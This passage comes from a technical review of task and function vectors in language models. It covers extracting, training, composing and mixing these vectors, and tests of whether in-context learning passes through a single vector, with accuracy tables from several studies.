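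Another approach trains the model instead of the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic tasks. Vectors extracted from these models perform much better than chance but slightly worse than the few-shot run. The paper attributes the shortfall to a weak and poorly localized encoding of the task. Adding a training procedure that encourages the model to form task vectors improves injected-vector results and leaves few-shot performance about the same. In these small models, then, how much a vector recovers depends partly on how the model learned to store the task, and can differ between models with equal few-shot accuracy.

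### The tasks on which extracted vectors failed

The most useful experiment would be to train a vector on the tasks where extracted vectors did worst. None of these studies does this for bijections, where Dong and colleagues found accuracy close to that of guessing the direction. The closest task in these studies is antonyms, which extracted vectors already handle fairly well. The studies also don't include a text task with arbitrary categories, such as labelling strings by length.

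Case-flipping would be a good task to start with. One could train a vector on half the alphabet, in both directions, and test it on the other half. High accuracy would show that extraction is the limit. Low accuracy would be weaker evidence, as the forty-vector result shows, unless many training runs with different settings all failed.

Longer answers have received more attention. Yang et al. trained a vector to make models prefer immediate rewards, using 500 questions such as whether to take one donut now or two in an hour. GPT-5 rated the answers, and the learned task vector scored higher than demonstrations in most of the models. An answer can be several words long, but it depends on one choice between two options given in the question.

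Kwon and colleagues applied their linear map to translation, summarization and GSM8K word problems, using LLaMA-3.1-8B. They fitted the map to either the first answer token or all tokens, then used it on either the first token or all of them.

| Benchmark | Query alone | Map for first token only | Map for all tokens | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | 28.4 | 30.5 | 29.9 | 35.7 |
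| Summaries of news articles | 22.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| GSM8K | 22.3 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 49.7 |

With the map for all tokens, net recovery is between 21% and 23% on all three tasks, far below the 62% for classification in the same model. The map for the first token does slightly better on translation and summaries, with net recoveries of 29% and 24%. A change at the final layer affects only the token predicted there, and later tokens can't attend to it, so those gains must come entirely from a better first token, after which the model continues on its own.

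On GSM8K, improving the start of a solution isn't enough, and using the first token's map at every step reduces accuracy to 1.6%. The correction that suits the start evidently harms the rest. A map fitted to all tokens can adapt because it computes a new vector from the current state at each step.

None of these tests covers answers whose parts need different operations, a case where Tikhonov and colleagues found that a single vector fails. The closest is Qi and colleagues' test of a learned task vector on mathematics, but they re-injected the vector at every token. For structured records, the comparable test would be to train one vector at the arrow, inject it once, and check whether the model completes the color, the city and the model name in order.

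## Adding and mixing vectors

Training a vector for a task requires labelled examples of that task, but arithmetic on vectors for simpler tasks might avoid this. If one vector makes a model copy the last item of a list and another makes it name a country's capital, combining them might make it name the capital of the last country in a list, with no demonstrations of the combined task.

Researchers have combined vectors for two purposes. In composition, a single answer requires two operations, such as picking the last item in a list, "France", and naming its capital, "Paris". In task superposition, the model assigns probability to several answers at once, one per task, such as "France" for copying and "Paris" for naming the capital. Answers with several parts are a separate problem because *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* and Tikhonov and colleagues found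 that each part needs its own vector.

### A parallelogram of tasks

Todd and colleagues tested composition on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Two ways of selecting an item and two things to do with it make four tasks:

| | Copy it | Name its capital |
|---|---|---|
| First item | Italy | Rome |
| Last item | France | Paris |

They extracted function vectors for three of these and calculated the fourth:

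> Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

This works exactly if every function vector is a sum of one part for the selection, one part for the transformation and a part c that all four tasks share. Then

> (c + last + copy) + (c + first + capital) − (c + first + copy) = c + last + capital

Subtracting First-Copy cancels "first" and "copy" and leaves c only once. Without that subtraction, the sum of Last-Copy and First-Capital would contain both selections, both transformations and c twice.

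The same procedure works for other transformations. The table gives percent accuracy for eight of them, each applied to the last item in a list. Each cell lists accuracy with ten demonstrations, with a vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task, and with the composed vector. Both vectors are tested on a bare list with no demonstrations. Todd and colleagues filtered the queries in their main tests but not here.

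| Output for the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| Capitalized word | 91 / 64 / 76 | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| First letter, capitalized | 75 / 76 / 95 | 85 / 89 / 89 | 67 / 60 / 68 |
| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Plural | 90 / 28 / 29 | 89 / 43 / 53 | 98 / 69 / 69 |
| Company that makes the product | 35 / 30 / 41 | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |
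| French translation | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |
| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7 | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| Average | 60 / 31 / 43 | 78 / 49 / 45 | 80 / 62 / 65 |

In GPT-J, the composed vector produces the right capital 60% of the time, nearly twice the accuracy with demonstrations and four times the accuracy with the extracted vector. It beats the extracted vector on seven of the eight tasks, though by only a point on plurals. Raw recovery, calculated from the averages, is 71% for the composed vectors and 52% for the extracted ones. Net recovery is unknown because the tables don't include accuracy on a bare list without a vector.

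The advantage of composed vectors doesn't hold in Llama 2 13B, where the composed vector scores 37% on capitals against 73% for the extracted one, and also does worse on French and antonyms. Raw recovery is 58% for composed vectors and 63% for extracted ones. In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector is never worse than the extracted one, and raw recovery is 81% for composed vectors and 77% for extracted ones.

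A vector composed by addition can score low because function vectors work poorly for the task, whether extracted or composed, rather than because the addition failed. Translating the last item into French is an example. Llama 2 70B does this correctly 84% of the time with demonstrations, but only 13% of the time with the extracted vector and 17% with the composed one.

Similar arithmetic seems to work on weights. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that recombining parameter vectors by analogy can implement new functions, and compares this with Todd and colleagues' vector sums.

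### Selecting a word and transforming it

Todd and colleagues conjecture that composition works because the model uses separate mechanisms to select a word from the context and to transform it. One mechanism would select "France", and another would turn it into "Paris". If different parts of a function vector trigger the two mechanisms, replacing "first" with "last" would change which word the model selects without changing the transformation.

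The results fit this idea but test it only weakly. All eight tasks use the last item, which is also the one nearest to where the model answers. A vector that conveyed only "name the capital" might well make the model name the capital of the last country, in which case Last-Copy and First-Copy would contribute little to the 60%. The natural control would be an ordinary country-capital vector tested on these lists, but the tables don't report that result. Composing a vector for the third item would be a stricter test, since the model has no obvious reason to favor that position.

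### Why a sum can beat an extracted vector

If function vectors were exactly additive, the composed vector would equal the extracted one and have the same accuracy. GPT-J's 45-point gain on capitals and the 36-point loss in Llama 2 13B are therefore both evidence against exact additivity. The additive account fits best in Llama 2 70B, where the two vectors' accuracies differ by at most eight points on any task.

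One possible reason for the gain is that GPT-J does the combined task badly even with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues build function vectors only from prompts that the model answers correctly, but GPT-J, with 32% accuracy, may represent the task poorly even when its answer is right. First-Capital and Last-Copy are probably easier for it, so their vectors may be cleaner. The capitals results in the two larger models are consistent with this, since few-shot accuracy is above 80% in both and the composed vector has no large advantage.

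The composed vector may also be longer than the extracted one, because whatever doesn't cancel in the formula adds up across three vectors. A longer vector makes the injection stronger. Davidson and colleagues found that in some models, adding one vector twice helped about as much as adding two different ones. Rescaling the extracted vector to the composed vector's length would show how much of the gain comes from the stronger injection.

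A vector can also outperform the demonstrations because the injected run has fewer irrelevant items in its prompt. If every list has five items, ten demonstrations put fifty countries before the query, and GPT-J has to infer that only one in five matters. The injected run's prompt contains only the five countries in the query.

### Two transformations in a row

Selection and transformation might be unusually easy to combine. In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried combining two transformations, such as finding an antonym and translating it into French. They trained each task vector on ten word pairs and added it at the last token in layer 4 of Llama-3-8B. To reduce overfitting, the training penalizes large entries and favors vectors that leave most attention heads unchanged.

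For a combined task, they added the two vectors without subtracting anything and compared the sum with a vector trained on ten examples of the combined task. The table gives the percentage of answers that match exactly. Its second column is the product of the two separate vectors' accuracies (80% for French, 62% for German, 51% for antonyms and 35% for synonyms), which is the accuracy expected if the two steps succeed independently.

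| Combined task | Product of separate accuracies | Sum of vectors | Vector trained on the combined task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym in French | 41% | 32% | 55% |
| Antonym in German | 32% | 24% | 55% |
| Synonym in French | 28% | 64% | 77% |
| Synonym in German | 22% | 60% | 78% |

The sum does far better than the product on synonyms, possibly because the model can skip the synonym step and just translate the word. A word and its synonym often have the same translation ("big" and "large" can both be "grand" in French), so the answer can still be right. This shortcut doesn't work for antonyms, where the sum reaches 59% of the directly trained vector's accuracy in French and 43% in German. GPT-4, which accepted any suitable answer, rated 73% of the sum's French antonyms as correct, but only 31% of the German ones.

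These results can't be expressed as shares of few-shot accuracy because Llama-3-8B's exact-match score with ten demonstrations in the prompt was 0% on both French and antonyms. The 0% probably comes from the prompt format or the scoring, since the older Llama-7B gets more than 80% on both tasks in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

A plain sum also can't specify an order, because f + g and g + f are the same vector. Order hardly matters for French antonyms, since translating a word and finding its opposite usually lead to the same word whichever comes first. But it matters for arithmetic. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) includes a task that adds 10 to a number and doubles the result, which turns 699 into 1,418. Doubling first and then adding 10 gives 1,408. The sum of a vector for "add 10" and a vector for "double" would be the same for both orders.

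Khandelwal and Pavlick tested few-shot prompts without injecting task vectors, but their results help explain when adding vectors could work. Even with ten demonstrations, models often fail to combine steps that they can do separately. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 got every separate step right, it still got the combination wrong in 20% to 100% of examples, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion one. Few-shot accuracy therefore sets a low upper limit for composition, and a vector that recovers a high share of it may still produce few right answers.

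They also decoded the hidden states layer by layer to see which words the model represents on the way to a correct answer. When it gives a Spanish antonym, the English antonym appears first. When it gives the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never becomes visible. Models tended to skip the intermediate answer on tasks where the step from input to final answer is roughly the same shift in embedding space for every example. (The name could be present in a form that the decoding misses, though a second decoding method gave similar results.)

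If an added vector works by triggering a procedure, two added vectors should combine best on tasks of the first kind, where the model runs one procedure after the other. On the director task, there may be no separate second step for the second vector to trigger. Injecting summed vectors on both kinds of task would test this.

### Attributes of objects in pictures

*On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models* (Shi, Wei and Inoue, 2026) tests sums of task vectors in three models that process both images and text. Simple tasks concern one attribute of an object (shape, color, material, size or position), and combined tasks involve two, such as "red cube". The images come from CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple solids, and GQA, which uses photographs.

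The task vector is the hidden state at the last text token of a prompt with three demonstrations and a dummy query. Shi and colleagues add it to the new query's hidden state at the same layer. The composed vector is the plain sum of two single-attribute vectors. The table shows accuracy, averaged for this report over the pairs of attributes.

| Model | Pictures | Three demonstrations | Vector from the combined task | Sum of two vectors |
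|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | CLEVR (10 pairs) | 73.5% | 68.5% | 66.5% |
| IDEFICS-8B | GQA (3 pairs) | 71.3% | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLEVR (5 pairs) | 68.6% | 41.8% | 19.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA (3 pairs) | 67.7% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CLEVR (5 pairs) | 55.6% | 64.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | GQA (3 pairs) | 65.7% | 63.3% | 59.7% |

In IDEFICS, the sum of the vectors for a task's attributes does about as well as a vector from the combined task. Sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors reach only 39% on CLEVR and 26% on GQA, so the choice of attributes matters. Sums of three vectors work only for some combinations. The sum for color, size and material scores 96%, compared with 86% for the vector from the combined task, but the sum for shape, color and position scores 52%, compared with 77%.

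Shi and colleagues conclude that task vectors in vision-language models are additive, but for CLEVR this is true of only one of the three models, IDEFICS. In LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, the summed task vectors score about 20%, which is lower than random sums score in IDEFICS.

The results on GQA look better, but they are unstable. For shape and color in LLaVA, the vector from the combined task scores 1% with two demonstrations and 65% with three, while the sum rises from 24% to 69%. In Qwen2-VL on CLEVR, adding the third demonstration lowers the sum's score for the same pair from 50% to 18%. It's unclear why one more demonstration would cause either change.

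The level of chance is also unclear. The answers in the paper's example prompts are "yes" and "no". If those in the scored tasks are too, guessing would give about 50%, and the sum for size and material in IDEFICS (49%) would be no better than guessing. Scores near 20% would then mean the model often gives neither answer.

Shi and colleagues also measure the cosine similarity between the sum and the vector from the combined task. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They find a similarity of 0.74 to 0.83 in IDEFICS, depending on the layer, and at least 0.85 in the other two models. The similarity is highest in the models where the sum fails on CLEVR, so it is a poor guide to whether a sum will work.

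The part that all hidden states share may explain this. Suppose this part, c, has length 3 and each attribute adds a part of length 1, all at right angles. The vector for the combined task is c + a + b, and the two simple vectors, c + a and c + b, sum to 2c + a + b. The cosine similarity between the combined vector and this sum is 0.98. But a sum for two wrong attributes would still have a similarity of 0.88 to the combined vector, because c is the largest part of both.

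The second copy of c may also hurt performance, since it pushes the state in a direction unrelated to the task. Todd and colleagues' formula removes the extra copy by subtracting a third vector. Subtracting an average task vector from Shi and colleagues' sums would be an easy way to test whether this is why LLaVA and Qwen2-VL fail.

### Several tasks in one prompt

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied superposition using prompts that mix demonstrations of three or four tasks, with 20 demonstrations per task in random order. One prompt demonstrates addition with the result in digits, English, French or Spanish, so "91 + 83 →" has four correct answers, from "174" to "ciento setenta y cuatro". Xiong and colleagues calculate the probability of an answer with several tokens by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.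 Llama-3 70B gave the four answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%.

They tested four such sets of tasks on GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, with 100 prompts per set. In every set, each model gave a non-negligible median probability to the right answers for at least two tasks. This is weaker than doing all the tasks at once. The models also didn't divide the probability evenly among the tasks, although each task had the same number of demonstrations.

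| Tasks in the prompt | How the models divided the probability |
|---|---|
| Sum in digits, English, French or Spanish | Llama-3 favored digits and Qwen-1.5 favored English; GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
| Capital, continent or capitalized name of a country | GPT-3.5 strongly favored the capital |
| First number, second number or their sum | Almost all of it went to the three correct answers |
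| First or last letter of a word, in upper or lower case | Both last-letter answers got almost none, and much of it went to incorrect outputs |

Xiong and colleagues describe the output roughly as a weighted average over tasks:

> P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

The superposition exists only in these probabilities. Once the model has written "cent", the rest of the answer will be in French, so the model completes only one task. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse.

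A model can divide its probability among the answers to several tasks even if it never saw mixed prompts in training. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to pick out one character from a string of eight, using prompts that each demonstrated a single position. When they then mixed demonstrations for the second and sixth positions equally, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%, and other proportions shifted the probabilities to match. In a separate test with six tasks on numbers, larger Qwen-1.5 models, up to 14 billion parameters, generally had more of the correct answers among their six most probable outputs.

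### Mixing two task vectors

To find out whether one vector can reproduce this effect, Xiong and colleagues mixed task vectors in Llama-3 8B:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each, all of the same task, and average the hidden state at the last "=" for every layer.
2. Put each layer's average in place of the state at "=" in queries without demonstrations, and keep the layer with the highest accuracy. This was layer 14 for copying numbers and layer 19 for translating them.
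3. Mix the vectors for two tasks as v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂, with λ between 0 and 1.
4. Inject v into 100 new queries and average the probability of each task's answer.

A convex combination of two vectors is a weighted sum whose weights are positive and add up to one. It lies on the line segment between the two vectors. It contains their shared part, c, exactly once, since λc + (1 − λ)c = c. A plain sum contains c twice, which may make it work less well.

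Injecting the mixture produced superposition. For a query with two numbers, raising λ moved probability from copying the second number to copying the first. When the tasks were translating a number into German and into Italian, the two correct translations were usually the most probable outputs, but other outputs together had a large share of the probability.

For comparison, Xiong and colleagues prompted the model with demonstrations mixed in the same proportions. These prompts produced fewer irrelevant outputs, and the probabilities changed more linearly with λ. The results appear only as curves, so the recovered share can't be calculated. They conclude that mixing vectors is enough to cause superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

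One would expect mixing hidden states to produce a curve. Suppose the log odds of the first answer over the second rise evenly from −4 to 4 as λ goes from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, the two answers are equally likely. At λ = 0.75, the log odds are 2, so the first answer gets 88%, whereas a prompt with three quarters of its demonstrations from the first task would ideally give it 75%.

Xiong and colleagues also examined the vectors that the model forms when it reads mixed prompts. In a two-axis plot, the state from an evenly mixed prompt lies about midway between the states for the single tasks, and the states from prompts with two of three tasks lie near the line between those two. The researchers take this as a sign that the model combines task vectors internally. However, the plot uses the axes that best separate the single tasks, so the states from mixed prompts may differ in directions it leaves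 out. Injecting those states directly would show whether they track the proportions better than the calculated mixtures do. If they did, they would have to contain something that a convex combination lacks.

### Later support for convex combinations

The patching experiment covers one model and two pairs of tasks. The closest later work is *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, which trains small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of hidden tasks, such as rolls of differently biased dice. After some number of rolls, the hidden state is approximately

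> h ≈ average state + Σ β(k) · θ(k) + part for the current token

where θ(k) is the task vector for die k. The weights β(k) are positive and add up to one, so this is again a convex combination. They approximate the probability that a Bayesian observer would give to each die after seeing the rolls. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, two further transformer blocks can turn such a state into the correct weighted prediction. It finds a related pattern in a pretrained model with Bigelow and colleagues' personas, where the weights shift as evidence in the prompt accumulates.

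This supports the view that models store convex combinations, but it isn't a replication, because the weights mean something different. Each sequence of rolls comes from one die, so the weights represent uncertainty about which die it is, whereas Xiong and colleagues' prompts contain several tasks. Suppose each demonstration is nine times as probable under its own task as under the other one. After 36 demonstrations of one task and 24 of the other, an observer who assumes that a single task produced the whole prompt would favor the first by 9¹² to 1, about 280 billion to 1. Xiong and colleagues' small GPT-2 models instead followed the proportions in the prompt, which here would be 60% and 40%. An observer who expects each line's task to be drawn separately would do the same. Both studies therefore support convex combinations, but they don't establish how a model sets the weights.

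### A mixture is not a rule for choosing

Superposition might seem to solve the problem of bijection tasks, which combine a mapping with its inverse. Consider two prompts about single letters:

> a → A, D → D, B → b, c → c
>
> a → A, B → b, c → C, E → e

In the first prompt, two demonstrations put the letter in upper case and two put it in lower case, regardless of the input, so either case is an acceptable answer to a new query. The second prompt also has two of each, but its rule is to flip the case, so the correct case depends on the input. Because the proportions are the same, a mixing weight of λ = 0.5 describes both prompts equally well.

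Suppose an experimenter injects an equal mixture of a vector for "upper case" and a vector for "lower case".

| Query | Answer in upper case | Answer in lower case | Equal mixture | Correct when flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | D | d | 50% each | D |
| D | D | d | 50% each | d |

As a description of the first prompt, the mixture is right. As a rule for flipping, it gives the correct answer half of the time, and changing λ doesn't help. At λ = 0.8, the model would answer 80% of lowercase queries correctly and 20% of uppercase ones, which is still 50% on an even mix. Flipping needs a weight that depends on the query x:

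> mixture: P(y | x) = λ · P_upper(y | x) + (1 − λ) · P_lower(y | x)
>
> rule: the same, with λ(x) = 1 for lowercase x and λ(x) = 0 for uppercase x

An experimenter who injects a fixed vector sets λ before the query arrives, but the later layers could still make the choice when they combine the vector with the query. For instance, if the model tended not to repeat its input, an equal mixture would make it flip the case every time. So although a mixture doesn't contain the rule, only an experiment can show whether a model would behave as if it did.

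The low accuracy of extracted vectors on bijection tasks suggests that models usually don't supply the rule. Dong and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the limited rank of the map that one vector can produce, but an extracted vector may instead contain both operations without the condition for choosing between them. If so, an equal mixture of the two one-way vectors should score about as well as a vector extracted from flipping demonstrations.

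A mixture may also fail to record which tasks went into it. If Todd and colleagues' formula holds, moving First-Copy to the other side and halving everything gives

> ½ (First-Copy + Last-Capital) = ½ (First-Capital + Last-Copy)

For the list from "Italy" to "France", mixing the tasks that give "Italy" and "Paris" produces the same vector as mixing the tasks that give "Rome" and "France", so a model that receives this vector can't favor one pair over the other. A prompt with demonstrations of First-Copy and Last-Capital has no such ambiguity. If a model favors "Italy" and "Paris" when given the mixed prompt but spreads its probability over all four answers when given the mixed vector, the prompt must convey information that averaging the two vectors loses. Llama 2 70B would be a good model for this test because its composed and extracted vectors have such similar accuracies.

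## Does in-context learning pass through a single vector?

Hendel and colleagues propose that in-context learning compresses the demonstrations into a single vector. This one-vector bottleneck combines two claims about ordinary few-shot runs, but most of the evidence for it supports a third, weaker claim:

- Trigger: one vector can make a model do a task it already knows.
- Route: in an ordinary few-shot run, most of the information about the task passes through one position.
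- Completeness: everything the model learns from the demonstrations fits in one vector.

Injection experiments have more or less settled the trigger claim for one-word tasks, where an injected vector closes about 55% to 90% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy. The other two claims are about what happens without injection.

One version of the route claim is trivially true, because anything the demonstrations contribute must reach the last position by the final layer. The claim is interesting only if, at some middle layer, the state at the last arrow holds the rule but not yet the answer, and later layers take little more from the demonstrations.

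### The argument and its three premises

Hendel and colleagues write an ordinary few-shot run as

> T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T is the model, S is the set of demonstrations and x is the query. A is the part of the computation that turns S into a vector θ, and f is the part that applies θ to the query. Some ways of learning from examples don't divide up like this. A nearest-neighbor method compares the query with every demonstration and copies the output of the most similar one, so it must keep the demonstrations until it has the query.

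The argument that language models do divide up like this has three premises:

1. The vector is enough without the demonstrations.
2. The vector doesn't depend on the query.
3. Later layers follow the vector even when the demonstrations are visible.

The injection experiments support premise 1. For premise 2, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA-7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. The vectors also seem to encode something about the rule. In LLaMA-13B, the vector for French-to-English translation decodes to tokens that include "English", and the vector for the previous-letter task decodes to tokens that include "alphabet" and "preceding", although none of these words was in the prompts.

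Premise 3 rests on an experiment with conflicting tasks. The prompt demonstrates task A, but the experimenters replace the state at the last arrow with a vector for task B, which takes the same kind of input.

| Demonstrations | Injected vector | Demonstrated task, no injection | Injected task, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capitalize | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
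| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

When the prompt contains demonstrations like "walk → walked" but the injected vector encodes the "-ing" form, the model completes "go →" with "going". Hendel and colleagues infer that the model relies mainly on the vector rather than the demonstrations.

### Enough in an empty prompt, but perhaps not needed in a full one

Premise 1 is true for many tasks, but it shows only that the vector is sufficient, because in an ordinary run every later layer can also attend to the demonstrations.

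However, Hendel and colleagues point out that, apart from position embeddings, running the later layers on the query alone is equivalent to blocking those layers' attention to the demonstrations. An injection is therefore close to an ordinary few-shot run in which the demonstrations can affect the answer only through a single vector. If the model keeps 80–90% of its few-shot accuracy under that restriction, the vector must convey the task well.

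But the other routes might be good too. To find out, one would cut the route through the last arrow and leave the others open:

1. Run the model on "big →" alone and save the state at the arrow after a middle layer.
2. Run it on the full few-shot prompt and put the saved state in place of the last arrow's state at the same layer.
3. Let the later layers finish, with the demonstrations still visible.

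If the model no longer answers "small", its answer depended on the information gathered at the last arrow. If it still does, the later layers can gather that information again.

The nearest existing evidence comes from experiments that remove attention heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads, which look back to earlier copies of the current token, with function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues' procedure selects. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to measure the damage from removing them. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations.

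Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average over a set of tasks. This erases what is specific to the current task but keeps whatever the head always contributes, so later layers still receive a fairly normal input.

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Because some heads score highly on both measures, they also tried removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

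This is the best evidence that ordinary few-shot runs use the components from which function vectors come. It is hard to explain as a side effect of redundancy, which can't easily make an unimportant head look important. Redundancy can, however, hide a head's importance. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) cautions that the effects of removing heads don't simply add up, and that a later block might rely on two heads but still work reasonably well with one. The small effect of removing induction heads therefore doesn't prove that they do nothing.

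Still, the result doesn't establish the route claim. Two percent of the heads in Pythia-6.9B is about 20 heads, spread over several layers. In GPT-J, one of the ten strongest heads is in layer 24 of 28. If that head adds task information that the earlier ones don't, no state in a middle layer contains all of it. But the head may only repeat what earlier heads supplied, in which case the route claim could still hold. And if the replacement applies at every token, some of the damage may come from losing what these heads do at earlier positions, such as the outputs of the demonstrations.

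The training history also suggests that function vectors aren't the only way models learn from a prompt. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the time induction heads appear, around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appear around step 16,000. In the smallest, 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head has a similar effect. Larger models may acquire the single-vector bottleneck with long training, in which case its absence from small or briefly trained models isn't strong evidence against it.

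### How far the vector is independent of the query

A vector computed with a dummy query still works when the new query is a different word, but the state at the last arrow could still contain information about the query in an ordinary run. Blocking attention to the query led to poor accuracy, so the computation seems to need some query, though it may not matter much which one.

The dummy is also the same kind of input as the real query. When the task is to name the color of a fruit or vegetable, for example, the real query might be "corn" and the dummy "plum". So the experiments test independence only among inputs that need the same operation. In case-flipping, a dummy might fix the direction of the flip for every later query.

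The bottleneck claim does not need all of this premise. The last arrow could hold the rule together with some information about the query and still be the only route from the demonstrations to the answer. But the vector would then no longer be a function of the demonstrations alone, so the model would not divide neatly into a part that learns the rule and a part that applies it.

### What an override shows

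In the conflicting-task experiment, the demonstrations show one task and the injected vector encodes another, and the model usually performs the vector's task. The demonstrations could still influence later layers directly, and strongly enough to produce their own task when there is no vector, so the result doesn't show that their direct influence is small.

Suppose the vector adds 5 to the log odds of "going" over the past tense "went", and the demonstrations, acting directly on later layers, subtract 2. The total is 3, which gives "going" a 95% probability against "went". In an ordinary run, the state at the arrow and the demonstrations both favor "went". Without the state's contribution, the demonstrations would still favor "went" by 2, a probability of 88%. A vector can therefore override the demonstrations almost every time, even in a model that would usually follow them without the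 state at the arrow.

In this experiment, with list-last demonstrations and a list-first vector, the model fails to give the first item 22% of the time. If most of those wrong answers are the last item, the demonstrations still have considerable influence. If they are unrelated words, the vector may just be imperfect. Accuracy on the injected task doesn't distinguish between these cases, though Hendel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may have lowered it.

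The injected vector overrides the demonstrations even though they have also shaped the states at the query. Injecting a neutral state from a bare prompt instead, as in the three-step test above, would measure the demonstrations' own influence without pushing the model toward another task.

### Cutting off the demonstrations halfway up

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) provide better support for premise 3 without injecting anything. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, they tested four models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters on few-shot translation between English and French. They blocked all attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer upward, then raised that starting layer step by step and scored the translations with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

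When the block starts in an early layer, the models barely translate. Moving its start later through the middle layers brings sudden gains, some of more than 20 BLEU points, and the score levels off well before the last layer. LLaMA-7B and GPT-Neo both have 32 layers. LLaMA-7B's score levels off around layer 14 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French, while GPT-Neo's levels off only around layer 25.

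Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the source sentence, to test whether the models had stopped needing attention altogether by then. GPT-Neo and LLaMA never returned to their normal scores, whatever layer the blocking started at. The later layers therefore still need the query but not the demonstrations, much as the formula f(x; θ) requires. The outputs are also whole sentences, whereas Hendel and colleagues' tasks have one-token answers.

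This establishes a bottleneck in depth, at least for translation, but not in position. With a source sentence of 20 tokens, at least 20 states lie above the cut, and any of them could carry the information that the task is to translate into French. Each newly generated token can also attend to the demonstrations in the layers below the cut. A single injected vector provides neither the multiple states nor the repeated access to the demonstrations. These models can also already translate, so the demonstrations mostly have to identify the task. A task with a new rule might need the demonstrations through more layers.

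### The vector as a backup copy

Dong and colleagues give an example of a vector that works when injected but contributes nothing in an ordinary run. Their small linear transformers store blends of the demonstrations at the arrow positions, but models trained on prompts without arrows reach the same error. The blends are unnecessary because the later layers can use the original demonstrations.

The blends become useful if training randomly blanks out tokens, a technique called dropout. Suppose each token has a 10% chance of being blanked out, and so does any demonstration stored at a single position. If a second position holds a usable copy and is blanked out independently, both are lost only 1% of the time. Dong and colleagues prove that dropout favors blends that weight the demonstrations more evenly. When each position can attend only to earlier ones, the predicted weights are larger for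 later demonstrations, and the task vectors of a real language model show a similar trend.

That similarity is weak evidence that vectors in language models are backups, since a preference for recent text could have many causes. Developers also don't always use dropout when they train language models. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalization disturb the computation much as dropout does. This is possible, but they don't test it.

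Yin and Steinhardt's results count against the backup account as a full explanation. If function vectors were only spare copies, removing the heads that produce them should do little harm while the demonstrations remain in the prompt, but it does a lot of harm. The linear transformers still show that recovery can be as high as one demonstration allows even when the model does not need the vector, so high recovery alone cannot establish that need in any injection experiment.

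### Models trained from scratch

Researchers can look for vectors in small models whose training is fully known. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* trains transformers on synthetic problems, including linear regression with six weights. In a three-layer model, a vector taken from a prompt with examples gives a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. Since the few-shot error can't be below zero, the vector closes at least 79% of the gap between random guessing and few-shot prompting.

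These vectors appear only if the prompt begins with a placeholder token, where the experimenter later injects them, and has nothing between each input and its output. When an arrow separates the two, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the researchers found no sign of a task vector. They suspect that pretrained models use the arrow's meaning as an anchor for summarizing the task, while the arrow is only filler for a model trained from scratch.

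As the models get deeper, information about the task spreads over several layers. In an eight-layer model, injected vectors perform at about chance, although the model learns well from examples in its prompt. Adding examples can also spread the information out. In some of the models, the vector is clearest after about four examples and then fades, while few-shot performance does not drop. Even where vectors work, they are often weak and mixed with information about particular inputs.

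To produce stronger vectors, the researchers add a second term to the training loss:

> loss = error with examples in the prompt + error with the vector injected

For the second term, they copy the state from a chosen layer while the model reads the examples, inject it into a prompt that contains only a new input, and measure the model's error on that input. This trains the model to put a usable description of the task in that layer. In eight-layer models, injecting the vector comes to work about as well as giving the examples, provided the chosen layer isn't one of the first.

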